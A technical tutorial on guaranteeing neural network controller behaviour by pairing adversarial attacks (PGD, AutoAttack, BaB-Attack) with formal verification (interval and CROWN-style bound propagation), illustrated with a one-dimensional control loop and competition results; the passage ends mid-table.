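# Combining adversarial attacks with formal verification to guarantee the behaviour of neural network controllers

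## Neural networks in control loops and the two ways to check them

A neural network controller takes in measurements of a physical system and returns a command, such as the torque on a robot's joint or the acceleration of a car. Work on neural networks in control dates back to the 1960s, as Everett (2021) recounts in *Neural Network Verification in Control*. Deep learning has revived the idea, because a large network can learn to control a system by imitating an existing controller or by trial and error in a simulator. However, training does not guarantee how the network will behave in situations it did not encounter. Tests cannot cover every possible input because the inputs are continuous, and a trained network can respond very differently to two nearly identical inputs.

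An adversarial attack searches for an input that makes the network misbehave, while formal verification tries to prove that no such input exists within a stated set. An attack can miss such an input even when one exists, and a verifier often runs out of time or is too imprecise to reach an answer. The two methods combine well because an attack shows how bad the network's worst-case behaviour is at least, and verification can show how bad it is at most.

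### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its equations give the next state x' from the present state x and the control input u, so that x' = f(x, u). The state is the list of numbers, typically positions and velocities, that the equations need in order to predict what comes next. The controller is a function π that turns the state into a control input. Substituting one into the other gives the closed loop,

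x' = f(x, π(x)),

in which every command changes the plant and every change in the plant alters the next command. Real machines move continuously, and for them the equations give the rate of change of the state, ẋ = f(x, π(x)). A digital controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading.

The smallest loop that shows the main difficulties has a single number as its state. Let x lie in [−1, 1], with 0 as the target. The controller is a network with two hidden units,

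π(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x),

where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is the kinked function that many networks use as their nonlinear step. When x is positive the first term vanishes and π(x) = −x. When x is negative the second vanishes, and π(x) is again −x. The plant is x' = x + 0.5π(x), which works out to x' = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. The specification, meaning the property to guarantee, is |x'| ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. It holds with room to spare, since the true range of x' is [−0.5, 0.5]. A person sees this at once from the simplified formula, but a program that works through the network unit by unit does not have that formula.

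### Specifications as the sign of one function

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe 12 more realistic loops in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which records a yearly friendly competition among tools that verify neural network control systems. In one, a lead car brakes suddenly and the controlled car must stay in a safe set for the next five seconds, keeping a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed. In another, a wheeled vehicle must reach a small region around the origin within ten seconds, despite a disturbance of up to 0.0001 on its acceleration. In a third, a quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there until five seconds have passed. Engineers often want a stronger form of this last property, that the system settles at its target for good, and they usually prove it with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every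 step.

All of these fit one template:

F(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a box B.

The box gives an interval for each coordinate of x. F is a margin that is negative exactly when the loop breaks the specification. For the car, F is the actual distance minus the safe distance. F is rarely a network by itself, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on applying one of the leading verifiers to control. It combines the controller, the plant's equations and perhaps a Lyapunov function, and the verifier treats the combination as one function built from elementary operations.

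The template also covers logical conditions. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) expresses "both conditions hold" as the smaller of two margins and "at least one holds" as the larger. In the one-dimensional loop, |x'| ≤ 1 means that x' ≤ 1 and x' ≥ −1, so F(x) = min(1 − x', 1 + x') = 1 − |x'|. Staying safe over many steps becomes a minimum over the steps, and reaching a goal at some step becomes a maximum over them. Li and Bunel both write the template with a strict inequality, F(x) > 0, which matters only when the worst case is exactly zero.

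### Two bounds on one number

Let m be the smallest value of F over B. The specification holds exactly when m ≥ 0. Computing m is usually hard because F can have many local minima, and a descent search may stop at one where F is larger than m. Determining whether m ≥ 0 often takes less work.

An attack tries points. It may sample them at random or improve them step by step along the gradient, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does. Whatever point x_a it reaches, F(x_a) cannot lie below m. A verifier works on the whole box at once and computes a certified bound L, a number proven to lie at or below F(x) for every x in B, and therefore at or below m. Together they give

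L ≤ m ≤ F(x_a).

If F(x_a) is negative, then m is negative, and x_a is a counterexample that anyone can check by evaluating F. If L is zero or more, so is m, and the specification holds. If L is negative and every attack value is non-negative, the sign of m remains unknown. The attack may have missed the worst point or the bound may be loose, and the gap between L and the lowest attack value does not show which.

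The one-dimensional loop shows the second case. An attack that starts at x = 0.2 finds F = 0.9, and moving to x = 1 lowers F to 0.5, the true minimum. A crude verifier treats x in [−1, 1] and 0.5π(x) in [−0.5, 0.5] as independent, although they always have opposite signs, so it allows x' to reach 1.5 and certifies only L = −0.5. Together, the attack and the verifier give −0.5 ≤ m ≤ 0.5. This leaves the question open even though the specification is true, and further attacks cannot help. If the specification is tightened to |x'| ≤ 0.4, the margin at x = 1 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so a single evaluation refutes it without any bound.

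CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified 14 of the 23 instances that Sasaki and colleagues list for it, falsified seven and left two unknown. One of the 14, a pole balanced on a cart, passed only after CORA's developers shrank every side of the box of starting states to 40% of its stated length. One of the two unknowns is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre. Its simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grew too fast over the 40 seconds to prove anything.

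The attack's bound may be wrong when the plant evolves in continuous time, because a numerical simulation only approximates F. CORA therefore uses a rigorous enclosure to recompute any run that seems to break the specification before it reports a violation.

### Where the two methods came from

Machine-learning researchers came to study attacks through adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a well-trained network misclassify it, and a large literature on finding such changes followed. Control engineers run a similar search, called falsification, on simulated machines. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews falsification methods.

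Verification grew out of efforts to prove computer programs correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) takes its notation from that work, writing a condition on the input, then the program, then a condition on the output. Bunel and colleagues trace the first method for verifying a simple network with one hidden layer to Zakrzewski in 2001. Verifying networks of non-trivial size became possible only after researchers exploited the fact that a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Bunel and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". The attack's half of the inequality expresses the same idea numerically.

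A second line of work comes from hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Engineers in that field compute reachable sets, meaning all the states a system could enter, for control loops with and without neural networks. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues now teach falsification and reachability in one framework in their textbook *Algorithms for Validation*.

### Soundness and completeness

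A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides the question. The crude verifier above is sound but incomplete. Its bound of −0.5 is correct but only justifies the answer "unknown". The network is linear on each of the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so treating them separately gives the exact minimum, 0.5. The same splitting decides any specification built from linear inequalities on a ReLU network, but each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-hard in general, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

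Terminology varies between papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) treats termination, meaning that a method finishes in finite time, as a separate property. Bunel and colleagues call methods that can only refute, including attacks, "unsound". However, an attack that answers only "violated" or "unknown" makes no false claims. The mistake is to treat its failure to find a violation as proof that none exists.

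VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying neural networks on their own, penalises wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels 15 successes. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. One entrant, SobolBox, samples points, refines the most extreme ones, and can return a verdict of "no violation" on that basis, which its own description labels "high-confidence but unsound".

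Attacks can also catch a verifier's mistakes. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that a method that is sound on paper may have bugs in its code. If an attack finds a point where F is negative inside a box with a certified bound of zero or more, the error must be in the verifier or in the two programs' arithmetic.

### What the adversary may change

A guarantee covers only the changes that the specification allows for. The simplest adversary picks the initial state within the box. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mainly distinguishes attacks on what the controller observes from attacks on how the plant behaves, through added forces or shifted parameters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on learned controllers, also covers changes to the control input before it reaches the plant. Each of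 these attacks adds a coordinate to the box B, so the template F ≥ 0 stays the same. In the one-dimensional loop, perturbations of at most 0.1 have the following effects on a single step.

| What the adversary chooses | Next state x' | Range of x' |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state x only | 0.5x | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Also a sensor error δ, so that the controller receives x + δ | 0.5x − 0.5δ | [−0.55, 0.55] |
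| Also an error η in the control input | 0.5x + 0.5η | [−0.55, 0.55] |
| Also a disturbance w that pushes the plant | 0.5x + w | [−0.6, 0.6] |
| Also the plant parameter b, between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of fixed at 0.5 | (1 − b)x | [−0.6, 0.6] |

An adversary with all of these powers at once can push x' to 0.78, still within the limit of 1. A sensor error changes the controller's reading but not the true state, so the specification must refer to the true state. A disturbance may change at every step, whereas a plant parameter such as mass usually stays fixed for a whole run.

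The aircraft benchmark Sasaki and colleagues describe shows how much these choices can matter. Nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. CORA's developers ran the loop from the same starting conditions, with an initial climb rate of −22.5, under two assumptions about the pilot. CORA verified that the aircraft stayed clear of the intruder when the pilot always took the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always took the one that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder.

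### The network, one step or the whole trajectory

The narrowest check covers only the network, for instance whether |π(x)| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. The controller above passes. But if the same network controls a plant that responds six times as strongly, x' = x + 3π(x), the loop becomes x' = −2x, which moves the state from 1 to −2 in one step. Because the network is the same in both loops, no property of the network alone could reveal this failure.

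For a one-step check, F includes the plant, as in the table. For a whole-trajectory check, F applies the loop repeatedly, so its inputs are the initial state and the disturbance at every step. In the one-dimensional loop, a 20-step trajectory gives F 21 inputs. The adversary's disturbances accumulate, so although the effect of a single disturbance of 0.1 halves at every later step, a disturbance of 0.1 at every step keeps the state near 0.2.

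The verifier's own imprecision accumulates too. Because each output of the network influences its next input, loose bounds at one step enlarge the set that the verifier must handle at the next. Everett regards this as a fundamental difficulty of closed loops. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery system, this growth of errors is why reachable-set tools are restricted to finite time horizons. The restriction does not apply to the one-dimensional loop, because every state in [−1, 1] lands in [−0.5, 0.5], inside the starting box. The same one-step argument therefore holds at every later step. For most plants, some states leave the starting box, and someone first has to find a set that no state leaves.

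## Searching for counterexamples with adversarial attacks

Most attacks lower the margin F by following its gradient, its slope along each input coordinate, downhill. The software that trains neural networks computes this gradient automatically, in about the time it takes to evaluate F a few times.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats a single update:

x_{k+1} = Π_B(x_k − α · sign(∇F(x_k))).

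The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every coordinate moves downhill by the same distance α. Π_B then projects the result onto the box by moving any coordinate that has left its interval back to the nearest end. The attack records the lowest value of F found so far and succeeds as soon as that value is negative. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the same update with a plus sign, to increase a classifier's loss instead of decreasing a margin.

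In the one-dimensional loop, F(x) = 1 − 0.5|x|. Starting from x = 0.2 with α = 0.1, the slope is −0.5, so each step raises x by 0.1. Eight steps reach x = 1. A ninth would reach 1.1, but the projection returns it to 1, where F takes its true minimum of 0.5. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the largest size the specification allows.

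PGD converges to a local optimum that depends on where it starts, so it is usually run from many random starting points. To test how much the starting point matters for image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed set for each of several images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

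### A spike that most starts miss

Such a point is easy to build. Add a narrow spike to the controller:

π(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 4·max(0, 1 − |x − 0.05|/0.01).

Three extra hidden units can produce the spike, which is zero outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06. At x = 0.05 the command is 3.95, so the next state is 0.05 + 0.5 · 3.95 = 2.025. This violates the specification |x'| ≤ 1, with F = −1.025. Outside the spike, the loop behaves as before and F falls as x moves away from zero. PGD with steps of 0.005 gives the following results.

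| Starting point | Movement | Final result | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | Left | x = −1, F = 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 to 0.04 | Right, into the spike | Violation | 2% |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | Towards the peak | Violation | 1% |
| 0.06 to 1 | Right | x = 1, F = 0.5 | 47% |

At most 3% of random starts can reach the spike, so the probability that 50 starts all miss it is at least 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Larger steps do worse because they can jump over the spike, as when α = 0.1 takes a start at 0.01 to 0.11.

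Plain random sampling does better than PGD here. The next state exceeds 1 for x between about 0.045 and 0.055, which is 0.5% of the box. Fifty PGD runs of 200 steps need 10,000 evaluations, and about 50 of 10,000 random points would land in that interval. This advantage disappears as the number of coordinates grows. If a failure occupied 0.5% of the range of each of six state variables, it would fill about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the box, and no feasible amount of sampling would hit it. Adding PGD restarts also becomes less effective. In one dimension, 500 restarts almost certainly find the spike, but if a start had to lie in a particular 3% of the range along each of two coordinates, all 500 would miss with probability 64%.

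### Flat and misleading gradients

PGD fails on the spike because the edges of the box are local minima. F is 0.5 at the edges and rises with any small move inwards, and the gradient there does not indicate the lower value at x = 0.05. A search can also stall because the gradient is zero.

Common features of controllers can produce zero gradients. A motor has a maximum torque, so designers cap the command. When the network's output exceeds the cap, a small sensor error leaves the command unchanged, so the gradient with respect to that error is zero. A sensor that rounds its reading to the nearest 0.01 makes the controller a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. With a zero gradient, PGD stays at its starting point, even if a slightly larger error would change the command completely.

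Machine-learning researchers call the general problem gradient masking, and it has repeatedly misled them. In the best-known case, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had reported robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, which came from steps without a derivative, added randomness, or chains of computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

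When a defence included a step without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence forwards but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the rounding sensor, this means treating the rounded reading as exact when computing the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but still useful over many attack steps. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, which would also suit a controller with noisy sensors.

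These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Tested on their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. One exception among the nine was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains the network on counterexamples found by PGD. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, close to the 46% its designers had reported.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds counterexamples that gradient attacks miss, a larger allowed perturbation does not raise the success rate, and an unlimited perturbation does not bring the success rate to 100%. They said that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues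 (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs cannot support a conclusive test.

### Ensembles of attacks

Each attack can miss counterexamples that another would find, so running several different attacks should miss fewer. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack on this idea in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks: FAB, two improved versions of PGD, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients.

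The improved version, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step size equal to the width of the allowed interval and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective, or the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far.

One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss, the usual objective for classifiers, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When that probability is almost 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any decision. Croce and Hein found that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 model because nearly all its gradients were zero, and that dividing the model's scores by a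 constant made the attack much more effective. The other version of Auto-PGD uses their alternative objective, a ratio of score differences that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

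The spike shows why that caution matters. Auto-PGD's first step would be 2, the full width of the box, so it moves every starting point to an edge. The attack returns to its starting point only if |x'| was already above 0.5 there, which is true for less than 1% of the box. On this problem, small fixed steps succeed about four times as often as Auto-PGD.

Recent work still finds the same failures. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks that were trained on voting data and not designed to resist attack. The networks were so confident in their answers that rounding error erased the gradient. A modified version of Croce and Hein's objective solved the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, withstood attacks through its own gradients but not attacks that used approximate gradients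 or none. Another, CRDR, remained robust, and the attack through its true gradients was the strongest or nearly so, as expected when gradients are informative. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists gradient masking as unresolved because no single test procedure covers every kind of system.

Plain PGD nevertheless finds most of the violations found in verification benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that runs PGD and then one round of bound computation. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for the most successful tool, even though it has results for only 17 benchmarks and the other tool for 24. The comparison may understate or overstate PGD's effectiveness, because some benchmark designers discard the instances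 that PGD breaks easily, and nobody knows how many counterexamples every tool missed.

### Sampling without gradients

Some plants are available only as a simulator that returns the next state but no gradients. Black-box attacks can still search for counterexamples because they need only the simulator's outputs. Most falsification tools that control engineers use are black-box.

SobolBox, the competition entrant mentioned earlier, samples inputs from a Sobol sequence, which fills a box more evenly than random points do. It then uses a local optimiser to refine the samples with the most extreme outputs. It treats the resulting extremes as the network's output range, although the true range may be wider, and checks that range against the specification.

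On the spike controller, the method can find or miss the violation depending on the number of sample points. The first 64 points of the one-dimensional sequence are the multiples of 1/32 from −1 to 31/32, and the spike lies between two of them, 0.031 and 0.0625. The optimiser extends the range of x' to [−0.5, 0.5], and the method wrongly reports no violation. With 128 points, one falls at x = 0.047, where the next state is about 1.4.

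Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, SobolBox found 317 counterexamples and gave 1,122 correct "no violation" verdicts. Another 55 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers noticed that the same input can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. When they accepted counterexamples within 10⁻⁶ of a violation, 382 more of SobolBox's "no violation" verdicts counted as wrong. Those 382 cases are close to ties, so the 55 are better evidence of missed failures.

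The 2026 version of SobolBox adds a particle-swarm search, in which many candidate points share information as they move, and a search for violations near the best points. Ladner and colleagues count 355 counterexamples and only two wrong answers, on 11 benchmarks instead of nine. But SobolBox also gave only 204 correct "no violation" verdicts, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

### Searching over neuron states

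Fixing every ReLU in a network as on or off makes the network a linear function, whose lowest value is easy to find. An attack can therefore search over on/off patterns instead of inputs.

The spike controller's five hidden units allow 32 activation patterns, but only five occur in the box. The points −1, 0, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 1 mark the ends of five intervals, one for each pattern. The next state is linear on each interval, so its extremes lie at the endpoints. Evaluating F at these six points finds the minimum, −1.025, without random starts.

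*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) had already optimised directly over these linear pieces, beating the leading attack of the time in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. Larger networks have too many patterns to list, so *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a verifier's methods to choose among them. Its BaB-Attack builds a tree in which each branch fixes one more neuron as on or off. For each partial pattern, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes a certified bound on F. The attack discards branches with a positive bound and favours those with the most negative bounds as it goes deeper.

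BaB-Attack also uses near misses from attacks that need less computation. These are inputs where F is positive but close to zero. If a neuron has the same state for almost all of them, BaB-Attack fixes that state. It also starts from a single near miss, frees the neurons whose states differ among the near misses, and passes the smaller problem to an exact solver.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack only on images for which AutoAttack and two kinds of PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps had found no counterexample, and α,β-CROWN could not prove that none existed. Across six networks, 3,200 images met these conditions. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of them, including 32 of 616 on one network and 26 of 1,207 on another. An exact solver without BaB-Attack's guidance found counterexamples for 56. On the first of those two networks, the unguided solver took 37 minutes on average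 when it succeeded, compared with under three minutes for BaB-Attack. Gradient attacks usually take seconds, so BaB-Attack makes sense only after they have failed.

An evaluation that relied on strong attacks would have counted each of the 88 images as robust. The other 3,112 remain undecided. Searching every branch would in principle decide them, but there are far too many.

### One-step attacks on learned policies

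The simplest attack on a learned controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, alters one observation and leaves the plant unchanged. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to policies that play Atari games from screen images. At each frame they changed the pixels slightly to make the policy's preferred action less likely. Scores dropped sharply, even though the attack computed each perturbation for a single frame without planning ahead.

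Many controllers output a continuous command, such as a torque. For these, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes an attack that looks for the observation that changes the action most. In the loop here, it would maximise (π(x + δ) − π(x))² over sensor errors δ of at most 0.1. This objective is smallest at δ = 0, so its gradient is zero there and the attack must start from a random error.

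Suppose the spike controller's true state is 0.1. A sensor error of −0.05 makes the reading 0.05 and sends the state to 0.1 + 0.5 · 3.95 = 2.075. The action-difference attack finds this error from 30% of random starts. FGSM applied to F itself misses it because its single step of −0.1 takes the reading to 0, past the spike. PGD applied to F with steps of 0.005 finds it from δ = 0. Without sensor error, about 0.5% of states in the box lead to a violation, but an adversary who chooses the error can cause one from every true state between −0.05 and 0.15, which is 10% of the box.

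A large change in the command can be safe. For example, a car that brakes harder than necessary still keeps its distance from the car ahead. F is therefore a better target than the action difference for a safety question. One bad command may also do no harm until several more follow, and finding such sequences requires attacking the whole trajectory.

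## Proving bounds on a network's output

An attack evaluates one point at a time, so it can miss a narrow spike in the output. A verifier avoids this by passing the whole input box through the network at once. The simplest method computes an interval for each neuron. Other methods use linear bounds, polytopes or matrices, which enclose the possible values more tightly but usually take more computation.

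The example is again the loop x' = x + 0.5π(x) on [−1, 1], but without the spike. The controller is then π(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), so the exact bound on |x'| is 0.5.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons that feed it. Take a linear step y = Wx + b in which input x_j lies between l_j and u_j. The smallest possible y combines each positive weight with the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight with the upper end. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as

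l_y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u_y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output range is [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

In the example, −x and x both lie in [−1, 1], so both ReLUs lie in [0, 1] and their difference π(x) lies in [−1, 1]. Adding the intervals for x and 0.5π(x) gives [−1.5, 1.5] for x', the same result as the crude verifier in the first section. This interval is too wide to prove |x'| ≤ 1. The range of π(x) was exact, so all the excess width came from the final addition.

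Vorobyov and Ilyushin show the same effect without a ReLU. If x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. Adding these two expressions gives 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

Splitting the box at zero is enough to prove the specification in this example. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is zero and π(x) lies in [−1, 0], so x' lies in [−0.5, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], x' lies in [−1, 0.5]. Together the two halves give [−1, 1], which just meets the specification. Splitting into narrower pieces of width w lowers the bound on |x'| to 0.5 + 0.5w, so proving a bound of 0.55 takes 20 pieces. Cutting each of six state variables into 20 pieces would produce 64 million boxes.

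Interval bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a verifier's work between two graphics processors (GPUs), which forced them to use intervals for some inner neurons. On benchmark networks with 256 neurons per layer, the certified lower bounds were still sound, but they were lower than the ordinary verifier's by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one, a drop large enough to make the bound useless.

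### Straight lines above and below a ReLU

Linear bound propagation tracks how each quantity depends on the input x by bounding it above and below with linear functions of x instead of numbers. Linear steps need no approximation, so only the ReLUs loosen the bounds.

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies in [l, u]. If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0, and if l ≥ 0, it is exactly z. Neurons of these two kinds are stable, and the verifier handles them without loss. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, so it may be on or off. For such a neuron,

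αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), for any α in [0, 1].

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, (l, 0) and (u, u), and no line below it is a valid upper bound over the whole range. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It matches the ReLU for negative z when α = 0 and for positive z when α = 1, but no single line does both. With l = −1 and u = 1, the inequality becomes αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5.

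### Substituting backwards to the input

The verifier starts from the exact expression for the quantity it wants to bound and replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines. The sign of the ReLU's coefficient decides which line to use. For an upper bound on

x' = x + 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x),

the positive coefficient of ReLU(−x) calls for the upper line, 0.5 − 0.5x. The negative coefficient of ReLU(x) calls for the lower line, αx, because subtracting less can only raise the result. Therefore

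x' ≤ x + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) − 0.5αx = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The slope is positive for every allowed α, so the right side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. Swapping the two lines gives the lower bound x' ≥ (0.75 − 0.5α)x − 0.25, which is smallest at x = −1. Together, these bounds show that

|x'| ≤ 1 − 0.5α.

At α = 0 the bound is 1.0, which just satisfies the specification. At α = 1 the bound is exact, at 0.5, without any splitting.

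In a deeper network the verifier repeats the substitution for each layer, from the output back to the input. At a ReLU layer, it multiplies each coefficient by the slope of the chosen line and adds the line's constant to a running total. At a linear layer, it multiplies the coefficients by the weight matrix. The result is a lower bound on the margin, F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The verifier can minimize a·x + b over the box directly, by setting each coordinate to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation to that needed for one gradient, since both take a single backward pass through the same operations.

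The lines for a neuron depend on its range [l, u], so the verifier first needs ranges for all the inner neurons. It can compute these by interval propagation and use backward substitution only for the output, a combination that *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls CROWN-IBP. It can get tighter ranges by treating each inner neuron in turn as the output and running the backward substitution for it. This is the standard form of CROWN, the algorithm that the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on. Because ranges in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

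### Choosing the slope α

Every α in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, so a verifier can search for the best value and stop at any point. The original CROWN algorithm chose α to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. When l = −1 and u = 1, that area is 0.5 for every α, so the rule does not distinguish an α that gives a bound of 1.0 from one that gives 0.5. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes α-CROWN, which instead improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound itself. In the example, raising α always improves the bound, so the ascent ends at α = 1.

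The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. For the command alone, the same lines give π(x) ≤ 0.5 − (0.5 + α)x, which reaches 1 + α at x = −1, so α = 0 gives the exact bound of 1 and α = 1 gives 2. A verifier can therefore get tighter bounds by keeping separate slopes for separate quantities, but these slopes can fill a GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a six-layer network whose weights take 1.5 MB. When the verifier split its problem and worked on 4,096 pieces at once, the slopes took about 1.5 GB.

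### Bounding the plant as well as the network

The method works for any operation that has a line above it and a line below it. The sine function, which appears in the equations of pendulums and robot arms, curves downwards between 0 and π, so a chord between two points on the curve gives the lower line and a tangent gives the upper one. Between −π and 0 it curves upwards, so the chord gives the upper line and the tangent the lower. If the input range contains zero, Li and colleagues use suitably chosen tangents for both lines.

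The chord and the tangent at the midpoint are at most 0.077 apart over [0, 1]. Splitting the interval in half reduces the gap to at most 0.010 over [0, 0.5] and 0.023 over [0.5, 1]. Smaller boxes therefore tighten the bounds on the plant as well as on the network.

Products appear whenever an uncertain parameter multiplies a command. Suppose the plant is x' = x + bv, where v = π(x) lies in [−1, 1] and b lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Both 0.6 − b and v + 1 are non-negative, so their product is too. Expanding (0.6 − b)(v + 1) ≥ 0 gives

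bv ≤ 0.6v − b + 0.6.

Multiplying the factors b − 0.4 and 1 − v similarly gives bv ≤ 0.4v + b − 0.4. Two more inequalities of this type bound bv from below. These inequalities are called McCormick envelopes, and each is linear in b and v.

The verifier substitutes the bound on v with α = 1, v ≤ 0.5 − 1.5x. The line 0.6v − b + 0.6 gives x' ≤ 0.1x + 0.9 − b, which is at most 0.6, the exact maximum of x'. The line 0.4v + b − 0.4 gives the looser bound x' ≤ 0.8. As with α, the verifier has to choose between the two lines, and any weighted average of them is also valid.

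This calculation used the network and the plant together. Everett notes that some earlier methods for computing reachable states assumed instead that the controller could output its extreme values at every state. In the running example, that assumption gives the interval bound of 1.5 again.

For smooth functions, a Taylor expansion with a proven limit on its error can also give linear bounds. This method requires second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), which certifies network models of physical systems, therefore uses CROWN for functions with kinks.

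### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues identify several causes of loose bounds. One is the loss of dependence between neurons in the same layer. In the example, x and −x are never both positive, but their ranges are both [−1, 1], which allows both to equal 1. Another is that estimated ranges are reused from layer to layer, so a loose range in an early layer loosens the lines in all later layers.

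Unstable neurons also loosen the bounds. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u·|l|/(u − l) for an input range of [l, u]. This gap is 0.5 for [−1, 1] and 0.09 for [−0.1, 1].

Widening the input set makes these problems worse, because ranges grow and more neurons become unstable. Salman and colleagues measured the effect on a normally trained network that recognises handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They allowed every pixel, measured on a scale of 0 to 1, to change by up to a fixed amount. The last column below uses the tightest bounds that any method can obtain by relaxing one neuron at a time.

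| Allowed change per pixel | Images that PGD breaks | Images that the bounds leave unproved |
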